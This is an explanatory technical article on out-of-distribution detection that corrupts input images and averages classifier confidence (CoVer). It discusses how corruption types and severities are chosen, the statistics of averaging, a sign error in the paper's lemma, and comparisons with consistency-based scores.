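# Choosing corruption types and strengths for test-time detection, and the role of validation data

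## What is being chosen when a detector corrupts its input?

Out-of-distribution detection means noticing when an input belongs to none of the classes a model has learned. An image classifier trained on cats, dogs and horses can only answer with one of those three classes, so it labels a photograph of a teapot as one of them, sometimes with high confidence. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al.), the standard benchmark for the task, calls such detection critical for systems that operate in the open world, where they receive inputs nobody planned for. A typical case is a driving system that meets a new kind of road sign.

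Some detectors corrupt the input on purpose. They blur the image, lower its contrast or add noise, run the corrupted copies through the same classifier, and use the resulting confidence to decide whether the original was familiar. Someone has to choose the types of corruption and their strength, and researchers have no accepted rule for doing so.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A known input (in-distribution, or ID) comes from the classes and the kind of data the model learned. An unknown input (out-of-distribution, or OOD) belongs to none of those classes, and the detector should reject it. The detector computes a confidence score $S(x)$, which is higher for inputs the model treats as known. It accepts the input if $S(x)$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$ and rejects it otherwise.

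The simplest confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. A classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ raw numbers, called logits. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives $K$ positive probabilities that add up to one. MSP is the largest of them, so an image with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an MSP of 0.7. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) reviews the main alternatives, which include the energy score (a summary of all the logits) and scores computed from the network's internal activations, feature distances or gradients. All of these scores leave the trained network, or backbone, unchanged.

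AUROC and FPR95 both measure how well a score separates known inputs from unknown ones. AUROC is the probability that a random known input scores above a random unknown one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, gives this interpretation and counts ties as half. Perfect separation gives 100%, and guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of known inputs pass, so lower is better. Some studies swap the roles, setting the threshold to catch 95% of unknown inputs and reporting the share of known inputs rejected, so it is worth checking which version a paper uses.

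AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. *What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists baseline results for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection as the known classes. Over four sets of unknown images, MSP averages an AUROC of about 82% and an FPR95 of about 67%. It therefore ranks a random pair of known and unknown images correctly about four times in five, but a threshold that keeps 95% of the known images would also let through about two thirds of the unknown ones.

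Difficulty also depends on whether the unknown inputs are near, meaning they closely resemble the known classes, or far, meaning they hardly resemble them at all. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) treats CIFAR-100 (similar photographs of other things) as near and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) as far. The division is less settled for ImageNet. Gursoy and Mansard count iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, as far, while the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) counts it as near. A claim that some corruption "works on near unknowns" therefore means little without knowing which datasets were counted as near.

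### The menu of corruptions

Nearly all the corruptions a detector of this kind might apply come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which used programs to imitate common flaws in photographs and applied them to ImageNet images. The purpose was to measure how well classifiers handle poor pictures, not to detect unknown inputs. The benchmark has 15 corruption types in four groups, plus one extra type per group that researchers can use for tuning, so they don't have to tune on the test corruptions.

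| Group | Main types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturate |

Shot noise imitates the graininess that comes from light arriving in discrete units, impulse noise scatters stray coloured pixels, an elastic transform stretches or squeezes small regions, spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens, and saturate makes colours stronger or weaker. Each type comes in five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), so the 15 main types give 75 corruptions. Some types also vary at random within a severity. For example, the program generates a new fog pattern for every image.

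Severity levels are not comparable across corruption types, so severity 3 fog is not equivalent to severity 3 brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich observe that fog tends to hide an object's class more than a brightness change does. To make the types comparable, they divide a network's error on each type by the error of AlexNet, an older network, on that type before averaging. A detector that averages confidence over corrupted copies does not make this correction.

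One also can't judge a corruption's strength by how much it changes the image. Kalita and Singh applied six mild operations of their own and recorded both the distance each one moved the image and how often it changed the predicted class, averaged over four networks. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moved images about half as far as a brightness change did (9.3 against 19.1 on their distance measure), yet it changed 21.7% of predictions, compared with 2.8% for the brightness change. Whether an operation is mild also depends on the network and the dataset. The same Gaussian noise changed 6.1% of predictions on CIFAR-10 and 21.9% on a set of retinal scans.

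Most detection research uses these corruptions to simulate damage that images might suffer in the real world. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), for example, applies the 15 main types at severity 5 to both known and unknown test images to check whether a detector still works when image quality is poor. When the detector itself adds the corruption, its type and strength become settings that someone has to choose.

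### How CoVer works

The method that made most use of this menu is CoVer, short for Confidence aVerage, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. It starts from a configuration, that is, a set of corruptions $C=\{c_1,\dots,c_N\}$, each with a type and a severity. The detector applies every corruption in the set to the input $x$, which yields $N$ damaged copies. It then runs the original and all the copies through the same unchanged network and computes a confidence score for each. Finally it averages the $N+1$ scores with equal weight and compares the result with the threshold. Written out with MSP as the score, the averaged score is

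$$S_{\text{CoVer}}(x)=\frac{1}{N+1}\left[S(x)+\sum_{n=1}^{N}S(c_n(x))\right],\qquad S(x)=\max_{k}\,p_k(x)$$

The detector computes $p_k(x)$, the probability of class $k$, by dividing the network's output for each class, $s_i(x)$, by a temperature $\tau$ and applying softmax. The temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities; Zhang and colleagues set it to 1. In an ordinary classifier the $s_i$ are the logits. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, $s_i$ is the similarity between the image and a short phrase naming class $i$, so the detector needs no training on the known classes. Other scores, such as energy, can replace MSP.

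Once the network and the score are fixed, the main remaining choice in the formula is $C$. With a good choice of $C$, CoVer reduced the average FPR95 over four unknown sets from 42.73% to 34.88% on ImageNet with CLIP. Each corrupted copy requires one more pass through the network, so using twelve corruptions takes thirteen passes, compared with one for plain MSP.

Averaging over altered copies is older than CoVer. In 2020, Bahat and Shakhnarovich averaged the predicted class's probability over transformed versions of an image. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites that work and uses a similar method, with eighteen copies made from nine corruption types at severities 2 and 4, to find photographs that a classifier will probably get wrong once someone re-photographs them from a screen or a print.

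Ordinary test-time augmentation, as *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) defines it, is closely related to CoVer but averages before finding the largest probability. It averages each class's probability over the copies, and the top confidence is the largest of those averages. CoVer takes the largest probability in each copy, whichever class it belongs to, and averages those. Suppose one copy gives 0.6 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog", and another gives the reverse. Augmentation averages both classes to 0.5, for a top confidence of 0.5, while CoVer's average is 0.6. A change of predicted class between copies doesn't lower CoVer's average as long as the confidence stays up.

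### Average confidence and consistency

A different family of detectors uses the same corrupted copies to ask how much the output moved. The result is a consistency score. Kalita and Singh build theirs from two parts. Label stability $L$ is the share of copies that keep the original predicted class, and confidence deviation $D$ is the average absolute change in the top probability. The score is

$$\alpha L+(1-\alpha)(1-D)$$

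with $\alpha=0.5$ by default. Gursoy and Mansard compare the full probability lists of the original, a mirrored copy and a slightly cropped copy, on the grounds that the predicted class can stay put while the rest of the distribution shifts. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) changes the style of the image, and reports that known inputs keep more consistent predictions than unknown ones.

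The two kinds of score can give opposite results for the same image. Suppose the model gives the same top class a probability of 0.2 in the original and in every corrupted copy. A consistency score would classify the image as known because the prediction never changes, but CoVer would probably reject it because the average of 0.2 is low. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a corruption that works well with one kind of score to work well with the other.

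Kalita and Singh compared averaged confidence with the consistency score on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Averaged confidence reached an AUROC of 0.939, plain MSP reached 0.920, and the consistency score fell slightly below MSP. The task was to tell the classifier's correct answers from its mistakes on known images, so the test included no unknown inputs. The two scores also used different copies of each image. The average used mirror images and two-pixel shifts, while consistency used the six mild operations. The comparison is decent evidence that the two scores carry different information, but weak evidence about which one detects unknown inputs better.

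### A worked example

An invented example with two images shows why the configuration matters. The model's confidence is only 0.55 on a known image, but it is overconfident on an unknown image, at 0.60. No threshold can accept the known image and reject the unknown one, because the unknown image scores higher. We then add one corrupted copy of each image.

| | Known image | Unknown image | Order |
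|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 0.60 | wrong |
| Mildly corrupted copy | 0.50 | 0.20 | |
| Average with the mild copy | 0.525 | 0.40 | right |
| Severely corrupted copy | 0.10 | 0.15 | |
| Average with the severe copy | 0.325 | 0.375 | wrong |

With the mild corruption, a threshold of 0.45 accepts the known image and rejects the unknown one. The severe corruption takes the same amount of computation, but the detector can't tell the two images apart any better than it could without corruption.

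A little algebra gives the general condition. Zhang and colleagues define the confidence difference as the original score minus the corrupted score, in other words the drop. Write $d_k$ and $d_u$ for the drops of the known and the unknown image. With one corrupted copy, the averages come out in the right order exactly when

$$d_u-d_k>2\,\bigl(S(x_u)-S(x_k)\bigr)$$

The original gap is 0.05, so the unknown image must lose over 0.10 more than the known one. Under mild corruption, the unknown image loses 0.40 and the known image loses 0.05, a difference of 0.35, which is well above the required 0.10. Under severe corruption, both lose 0.45, so the difference is zero. With $N$ copies, the same reasoning applies to the summed drops, and the factor of 2 becomes $N+1$.

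So a large drop in confidence helps only if it is larger for the unknown image than for the known one. A corruption can be too strong, as here, or too weak. If it took the known image from 0.55 to 0.54 and the unknown one from 0.60 to 0.58, the drops would differ by only 0.01 and the unknown image would still score higher. CoVer depends on a corruption between these extremes, where the model loses more confidence on unknown images it was overconfident about than on known images it was unsure about.

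A consistency score has the same problem. If both images keep their predicted class, Kalita and Singh's formula gives the known image 0.975 and the unknown one 0.80 under mild corruption, but gives both 0.775 under severe corruption.

### How many configurations there are

CoVer has 18 corruption types to choose from, all nineteen except frost. At five severities each, that makes 90 single corruptions, few enough to try one by one. There are far too many sets of corruptions to try them all. If a configuration may use each type at most once, every type has six possibilities (absent, or present at one of five severities), which gives $6^{18}$, or about $10^{14}$, configurations. If a type may appear at several severities at once, each of the 90 corruptions is either in or out, which gives $2^{90}$, or about $10^{27}$, configurations.

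The larger count applies because Zhang and colleagues do combine two severities of the same corruption type. For CLIP with the MSP score, they use brightness, Gaussian blur, motion blur, saturate, defocus blur and fog, each at severities 1 and 2, which makes twelve copies. For ReAct, a method that clips unusually large activations inside the network, they use only contrast at severity 3. The corruptions have to be chosen separately for each method.

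Once each image has been run through the network 91 times and the results stored, the averaged score for any configuration can be computed without running the network again. But even at a billion configurations a second, trying them all would take about 28 hours in the narrower space and some 39 billion years in the full one. Any practical search covers only a small fraction of the options, so whoever runs it needs a way to decide which configurations to try and when one is good enough.

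In their discussion of limitations, Zhang and colleagues write that, apart from the use of a validation set (they used SVHN), their approach "lacks a standardized criterion for selecting the types and intensities of corruptions". Theory does not yet provide one either. They have an empirical explanation of why averaging works but no rigorous one, and on the project page for *What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?* they invite other researchers to find it. Without a rigorous explanation, nobody can derive the right type or severity from first principles, so the choice comes down to trying corruptions on data.

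## Why can corruption help, and what makes one corruption better than another?

Corrupted copies are poor evidence on their own. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the contrast of their test images at severity 5 and scored only the corrupted copies with CLIP, FPR95 was 88.6%, compared with 42.7% for the originals. Averaging the two scores lowered it to 37.0%. Any explanation of CoVer has to account for why averaging in the much weaker score improved detection.

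### Confidence mutation

Zhang and colleagues begin their explanation by sorting images into confident known, unconfident known, overconfident unknown and unconfident unknown. The original score already ranks confident known images above unconfident unknown ones, so the mistakes come from unconfident known and overconfident unknown images, whose scores overlap.

Within that range, they report, the same corruption costs the unknown images more confidence than the known ones. They call this confidence mutation. With $d_k$ and $d_u$ for the drops of known and unknown images, as before, the claim is

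$$\mathbb{E}[d_k]<\mathbb{E}[d_u]\qquad\text{for images with similar original confidence.}$$

The restriction to similar confidence is essential. Over all images the inequality is probably reversed, because known images that start with high confidence can drop a long way. Zhang and colleagues assume in their statistical appendix that the average score drops more for known images than for unknown ones.

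The direct evidence is a set of scatter plots for only one corruption and one unknown set. Zhang and colleagues drew random images from the four groups, with ImageNet as known and iNaturalist as unknown, and plotted the model's confidence on each image before and after a contrast reduction at severity 4. The improvements they measured with other corruptions and unknown sets fit the claim, but would also appear if averaging worked for a different reason.

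### The frequency explanation

One possible reason unknown images lose more confidence is that corruption more easily destroys the features behind it. An image's low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual changes of colour, while its high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the features identifying a known object sit mostly in the low frequencies, where corruption does little harm. An unknown image contains no known object, so any confidence the model has must come from something incidental, such as a texture, which corruption wipes out.

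They support this with Fourier transforms and saliency maps. The Fourier transforms separate the low and high frequencies of a few randomly drawn images, before and after the contrast reduction. The saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that the model responds to most. In a photograph of a formal garden (an unknown image), the highlighted regions lose their influence after corruption, while in several unconfident known images the model keeps responding to the object. In one confident known image, however, corruption strengthens the response to irrelevant areas and confidence falls. Zhang and colleagues picked the saliency examples by hand, so the maps illustrate a mechanism but don't show how common it is. They write, cautiously, that corruptions "might act as perturbations of high-frequency features".

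They also write the idea as a formula, in which the expected drop is proportional to a divergence between two model outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}[d]\propto \mathrm{KL}\bigl(f(\Gamma(c(x)))\,\|\,f(\Gamma(x))\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, $\Gamma$ extracts part of the image's frequencies, and KL measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. They fit no coefficient to the formula. If $\Gamma$ keeps the low frequencies, as their text implies, the formula is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. A corruption that removed only fine detail would leave the low frequencies untouched, so the divergence would be zero. The formula would then predict no drop for the images that should lose the most.

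In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured which frequencies each corruption changes. They subtracted original CIFAR-10 images from their corrupted versions and averaged the frequency content of the differences. Blurs mostly remove or alter high frequencies, and noise also affects them relatively heavily. Fog and contrast changes mainly affect low frequencies.

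Removing high-frequency detail doesn't explain which corruptions worked best in CoVer. Of the 90 single corruptions that Zhang and colleagues averaged with the original, the best were contrast at severity 4, with an FPR95 of 35.3%, and fog at severity 5, with 36.9%. Both act mainly on low frequencies. Defocus blur also did well (37.6% at severity 2), as the explanation predicts, but Gaussian noise at severity 5 raised FPR95 to 45.2%, worse than using no corruption. The comparison is imperfect because the frequency measurements come from much smaller images. Lowering contrast also weakens fine detail along with everything else.

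High-frequency detail can also be meaningful to a classifier. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on images stripped of their low frequencies, and the classifiers reached 50% accuracy from detail that people can barely see. Accuracy fell faster when they removed low frequencies than high ones, so the low frequencies matter more, as Zhang and colleagues suppose. But classifiers rely on fine detail in known images too, so a corruption that destroys it will lower their confidence on known images as well as unknown ones.

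Even a full description of a corruption's frequencies may not predict its effect on a model. Yin and colleagues made a "fog noise" with the same average frequency profile as fog and trained a classifier on images containing it. Accuracy on the strongest fog fell from 74% to 46%, although the training should have improved it if the frequency profile were what mattered.

### A simpler explanation: a second noisy reading

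Confidence mutation could also arise without any special weakness in unknown images. Overconfident unknown images are selected for having unusually high scores for their group, and unconfident known images for having unusually low ones. If chance contributed to those scores, a second measurement should move each image's score back towards its group's average, an effect called regression to the mean.

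Suppose known images average 0.7 and unknown images 0.5, with equal spreads, and the correlation between an image's first and second scores is 0.5 within each group. If a known image and an unknown image both score 0.6 at first, their expected second scores are 0.65 and 0.55. If the corruption also lowers every score by 0.1, the expected scores become 0.55 and 0.45, so the known image loses 0.05 and the unknown image loses 0.15. This difference is confidence mutation, and it appears even though the corruption lowers both groups' scores by the same amount.

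Kalita and Singh's result for mirrored and shifted copies fits this account. A mirror image keeps all the fine detail of the original, yet averaging confidence over such copies still improved the detection of classification errors. The support is modest because detecting classification errors is a different task from detecting unknown inputs, and both explanations could be partly true.

The two accounts imply different choices of corruption, though. If the frequency account is right, one should look for corruptions that remove misleading detail. If the second-reading account is right, almost any change to the image will do, as long as the new scores still separate known from unknown and their errors differ from those of the original score.

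### When averaging lowers the error rate

A little statistics makes this precise. Suppose the known scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_{in}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{in}$, and the unknown scores follow one with mean $\mu_{out}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{out}$. The detector accepts scores at or above the threshold. To accept 95% of known inputs, the threshold must sit 1.645 standard deviations below their mean:

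$$\lambda=\mu_{in}-1.645\,\sigma_{in}$$

FPR95 is the share of unknown scores at or above $\lambda$. With $\Phi$ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value, this is

$$\text{FPR95}=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda-\mu_{out}}{\sigma_{out}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{out}-\mu_{in}+1.645\,\sigma_{in}}{\sigma_{out}}\right)$$

Since $\Phi$ is strictly increasing, averaging helps if and only if it lowers the fraction in the last bracket. A wider gap between the means or a smaller spread among known scores lowers this fraction.

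Averaging the original and corrupted scores usually shrinks both the gap between the two groups, which makes detection harder, and the spread within each group, which makes it easier. The gap after averaging is the mean of the original gap and the gap between the corrupted scores, so it shrinks whenever corruption brings the groups closer together. The spread shrinks because random errors in the two scores partly cancel. If both scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ within a group, their average has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$.

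Suppose the original scores of known and unknown images have a gap of 2.0, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. A gentle corruption reduces the gap to 1.6, and a harsh one reduces it to 0.6. Under either corruption, each group's scores still have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation with the original scores is 0.28 for known images and 0.62 for unknown ones.

| | Original only | Average with gentle copy | Average with harsh copy |
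|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between means | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Spread of known scores | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Spread of unknown scores | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| FPR95 | 36% | 30% | 51% |
| AUROC | 92.1% | 93.3% | 86.0% |

Used alone, the gentle copies would have an FPR95 of 52%, far worse than the original's 36%, but averaging the two scores lowers it to 30%. CoVer's contrast experiment shows the same pattern, which requires only two imperfect scores that err on different images. With the harsh copies, averaging shrinks the gap by more than the smaller spread can offset. At the spreads in the table, averaging lowers FPR95 only if the averaged gap stays above about 1.64.

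However, how badly the copies do alone does not reliably predict whether averaging them in will help. The harsh copies would have an FPR95 of 85% alone, slightly better than the 88.6% for contrast at severity 5, yet the real average with the contrast scores improved on the original. This may be because strong contrast reduction compresses the corrupted scores into a narrow range, so they shift the average less than they would under the equal spreads assumed here.

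AUROC has a slightly higher break-even point. In the same example, averaging improves AUROC only if the averaged gap stays above about 1.70, so a gap between 1.64 and 1.70 improves FPR95 but worsens AUROC. Zhang and colleagues found a similar split when they tested CoVer on small subsets of ImageNet with closely related classes. In three of the four pairings, FPR95 improved while AUROC got slightly worse. With twenty known classes and ten unknown ones, for example, FPR95 fell from 17.1% to 14.6% and AUROC fell from 97.69% to 97.60%. The choice of configuration can therefore depend on which measure is used to select it.

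A smaller spread in the unknown scores keeps more unknown images below the threshold if their average score is already below it, which is the case when FPR95 is under 50%. When FPR95 is over 50%, the average is above the threshold, and a smaller spread causes more unknown images to be accepted as known. Plain MSP has an average FPR95 of 42.7% on CLIP and 67.0% on ResNet-50, so the same narrowing could help on CLIP and hurt on ResNet-50.

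Real confidence scores are not normally distributed, so the percentages are only illustrative. FPR95 depends on the least confident 5% of known images, and a mean and standard deviation may describe their scores badly.

### The sign in CoVer's lemma

The "Preliminary Statistical Analysis" appendix to the CoVer paper also uses normal distributions but reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Zhang and colleagues assume that averaging narrows the gap between the means and reduces the spread of known scores more than that of unknown scores. From these assumptions they derive a lemma that FPR95 goes down.

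The harsh corruption in the table is a counterexample. Both assumptions hold, since the gap narrows from 2.0 to 1.3 and the known spread falls by 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the unknown spread. But FPR95 rises from 36% to 51%.

The discrepancy seems to come from a reversed sign. With the acceptance rate set to 95%, their formula is

$$\text{FPR95}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{in}-\mu_{out}+1.645\,\sigma_{in}}{\sigma_{out}}\right)$$

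The formula places the threshold above 95% of the known scores and counts the unknown scores below it. That would be correct for a detector that accepts low scores, but the decision rule earlier in the paper accepts high ones. With equal spreads and a known mean above the unknown mean, the formula always gives an FPR95 above 95%, so it cannot produce the 42.7% that Zhang and colleagues measured for CLIP. For the original score in the table, it gives 99.99%, but the correct figure is 36%. Because the formula reverses the sign of the gap, a narrower gap looks like an improvement.

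The formula may have come from an earlier paper with two of the same authors, although Zhang and colleagues don't say so. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares each image with thousands of words unrelated to the known classes and counts the matches. A low count indicates a known image, so the formula is correct for counts but wrong when applied unchanged to confidence.

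None of this affects CoVer's measured results, but once the sign is corrected, averaging may or may not help under the lemma's assumptions.

### Why the best corruption depends on the unknown inputs

It is hard to choose a corruption in advance because the corrected formula depends partly on the mean and spread of the unknown scores, which a developer usually doesn't have. The developer can calculate the threshold for any corruption, since it depends only on known scores.

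The two averaged columns of the table can describe a single corruption tested on two different sets of unknown images. The spread on known images is 0.8 in both columns, and only the gap differs. Suppose another corruption has a known spread of 0.9, an unknown spread of 0.9 and a gap of 1.6 on both sets, giving an FPR95 of 45% each time. The first corruption is better on one set (30% against 45%) and worse on the other (51% against 45%), and we could not tell which case applies from any amount of known data.

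In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, averaging in a copy with speckle noise at severity 5 cut CLIP's FPR95 on iNaturalist from 31.0% to 19.3%, but raised it on SUN, a collection of scene photographs, from 37.6% to 44.4%. The known images were the same in both tests, so the difference comes from how the noise changed the scores of the unknown images.

Zhang and colleagues say in their discussion of limitations that effective corruptions disturb only non-semantic features. This is close to circular as a rule for choosing corruptions, because without a way to identify non-semantic features beforehand, we learn that a corruption spared the semantic ones by seeing that it worked.

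### What a changed prediction can reveal

Consistency scores use the copies differently, and Kalita and Singh worked out when these scores add information beyond the original output. Their Decision Consistency Framework makes six mild changes to each image: a 2-degree rotation, a 10% increase in brightness, a 10% increase in contrast, faint Gaussian noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression at quality 75. Most of their tests measure how well the method detects mistakes on known images, not unknown inputs.

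The theory begins with the logit margin $\gamma$, the difference between the largest logit and the second largest. Let $\Delta$ be the list of changes that a corruption makes to the logits. For the prediction to flip from class $a$ to class $b$, the logit of $b$ must catch up with that of $a$, and it starts at least $\gamma$ behind. The change in $b$ minus the change in $a$ must therefore be at least $\gamma$. The difference between two entries of a list is never more than $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the whole list, so a flip requires

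$$\gamma\le\Delta_b-\Delta_a\le\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

For example, if the logits are 5, 3 and 1, the margin is 2, and flipping the prediction requires changing the logits by a vector of length at least $2/\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$. Lowering the first logit by 1 and raising the second by 1 is a change of exactly that length, and it produces a tie. The inequality holds for every classifier and every corruption.

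A flip thus depends on the margin and on how far the corruption moved the logits. The margin can be computed from the original image, so flips can add information only through the movement. Kalita and Singh express this as a redundancy condition. Suppose that, among images with the same original logits, corruption moves the logits of correctly and incorrectly classified images in the same way. Then no score built from label stability and confidence changes can beat the best possible score built from the original logits alone.

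They tested this by sorting images into ten groups by margin and checking, within each group, whether the size of the movement separated correct predictions from mistakes. Over 84 runs, the average AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance. Mild corruptions moved correct and incorrect images by about the same amount, and the images that flipped mostly had small margins to begin with.

To use the inequality in practice, one can measure how far the six changes move the logits on a set of unlabelled images, and set a margin threshold that the movement rarely exceeds. A new image whose margin is above the threshold is very unlikely to flip, so the detector can skip its corrupted copies. With a permitted failure rate of 5%, Kalita and Singh certified 23% of images this way, and only 0.02% of all images were certified and then flipped. Coverage ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10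 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, a set of larger photographs.

The consistency score did worse than plain MSP in every family of models, across 201 evaluations in total. The "frozen" networks in the table keep their ImageNet weights and get only a new final layer.

| Models | Evaluations | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
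| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen mixed architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Groups of five final layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 |

For the frozen convolutional networks the deficit was 0.057, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.043 to 0.073, and computing the score took 8 to 15 times as long. Consistency also added little when combined with other scores. When Kalita and Singh added label stability to a model that already used MSP and the margin, AUROC rose by 0.001.

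Predictions can also be stable and wrong. In one dataset of retinal scans, few training images showed drusen, which are small deposits under the retina. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans in the test set, but its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers.

### Why averaging and measuring disagreement differ

Averaged confidence beat MSP on the 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 (0.939 against 0.920), but the consistency score there used different copies. The thirteen mixed architectures allow a fairer comparison, because Kalita and Singh computed both an average and an agreement score from mirrored and shifted copies. Averaged confidence reached 0.865, the same as MSP, and label agreement reached 0.742. Averaging therefore does not always improve on MSP, but it worked much better than agreement here.

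A simple model shows why. Write the original score as $m+e_1$ and the score of a copy as $m+e_2$, where $m$ is the confidence that the image deserves and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent errors of equal size. The average and the difference are

$$\frac{(m+e_1)+(m+e_2)}{2}=m+\frac{e_1+e_2}{2},\qquad (m+e_1)-(m+e_2)=e_1-e_2$$

Averaging keeps $m$ and halves the variance of the error, while subtracting removes $m$ and doubles the variance. So a measure of disagreement can help only if the errors are larger for one group of images than for the other, and the test within margin groups showed almost no such difference.

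The redundancy condition does not rule out the gain from averaging. It limits what any score can add to the best possible use of the original logits, but MSP is only one simple use of them, and an average may come closer to the best. Kalita and Singh tested the condition only for the six mild changes, so mirroring and shifting may also reveal something that those changes do not.

Their result does not refute confidence mutation, because the two studies tested different things. They compared correct with incorrect predictions on known images, used very mild changes and measured how far the logits moved. Zhang and colleagues compared known with unknown images, often under stronger corruption, and measured the drop in confidence. Grouping known and unknown images by their original confidence and comparing the drops within each group would settle the matter. Repeating this test with mirrored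 copies would help to separate the frequency explanation from the second-reading one.

The redundancy condition should fail when something has distorted the original output, and Kalita and Singh found such a case by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The noise made the networks overconfident, and consistency detected mistakes better than the margin did, by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC. Blur was the most useful single operation, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. Blur partly removes noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. Zhang and colleagues propose something similar for unknown images, but Kalita and Singh knew what had caused the errors and which operation would undo it. The benefit largely disappeared when the detector had not been trained on similar noise.

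Kalita and Singh also ran a smaller test on unknown images, using the 14 CIFAR-10 networks. With all six changes, consistency scored lower than MSP on the far set, SVHN (0.841 against 0.890), and slightly lower on the near set, CIFAR-100 (0.844 against 0.853). With Gaussian noise as the only change, consistency reached 0.910 on SVHN and beat MSP in 39 of 42 runs, which they had not predicted. On CIFAR-100, using only Gaussian noise raised the score to just 0.846, still below MSP.

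## How much do type and strength matter?

Changing only the corruption can turn CoVer from a clear improvement into a clear loss. Zhang and colleagues ran 90 tests of CoVer with a single corrupted copy, one for each combination of 18 corruption types and five severities. The model was CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder. The known images came from ImageNet, and the unknown ones from iNaturalist, SUN, Places (scene photographs) and Textures.

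Without corruption, FPR95 averaged 42.73% over the four unknown sets. The best corruption, contrast at severity 4, lowered it to 35.33%, and the worst, elastic transform at severity 5, raised it to 55.33%. AUROC varied less, ranging from 87.05% to 92.32% with corruption, compared with 90.76% without it.

Of the 90 corruptions, 50 lowered the average FPR95 and 40 raised it, so one picked at random would have been only slightly more likely to help than to hurt. The mean over all 90 is 42.3%, hardly better than using no corruption, so the benefit here comes from choosing well. This also limits the second-reading explanation, since many changes to the image did not help in this experiment.

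Zhang and colleagues give no error bars for these figures, and more than a dozen of the 90 results are within half a point of the uncorrupted result. The split between 50 and 40 is therefore approximate, but chance is very unlikely to produce a range of 20 points.

### Stronger is sometimes better

The effect of severity depends on the corruption type. The table gives the average FPR95 for seven of the 18 types, and a value below 42.73% is an improvement.

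| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 41.49 | 41.16 | 41.15 | 40.76 | 40.13 |
| Fog | 39.68 | 39.18 | 37.54 | 37.52 | 36.91 |
| Contrast | 41.64 | 40.68 | 38.65 | 35.33 | 36.95 |
| Motion blur | 38.63 | 37.95 | 38.13 | 40.58 | 42.31 |
| Zoom blur | 38.76 | 40.98 | 43.49 | 45.36 | 47.81 |
| Elastic transform | 40.72 | 43.61 | 45.27 | 47.91 | 55.33 |
| Impulse noise | 45.48 | 45.27 | 45.73 | 45.25 | 45.30 |

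Detection improves as brightness and fog corruptions get stronger, but worsens with each increase in zoom blur or elastic transform. With motion blur, it improves slightly up to severity 2 and then worsens. Impulse noise harms detection by almost the same amount at every severity.

Zhang and colleagues say that spatter and elastic transform fail because they damage the content of the image too much. Yet both helped at severity 1, with an FPR95 of 41.22% for spatter and 40.72% for elastic transform, so excluding either type entirely would have discarded a setting that worked.

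Corruption type alone accounts for about 60% of the variance among the 90 results, and severity alone for only about 7%. The remaining third comes from the combination of the two, because a stronger setting helps some types and hurts others. Severity 2 would be the safest single setting for all types, since it beat the uncorrupted score for 14 of the 18, compared with eight at severity 5. The average difference is small, though, with a mean FPR95 across all types of 41.4% at severity 2 and 43.5% at severity 5.

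The same severity number can mean different amounts of damage for different corruption types. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) describes an attempt to correct this for six new corruptions that imitate faulty camera sensors. The researchers compared 500 clean images per dataset with their corrupted versions, using two standard measures of image similarity, and tuned each severity to match the damage from Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions. Even then, severity 5 of the new types was often harsher than severity 5 of the ordinary ones.

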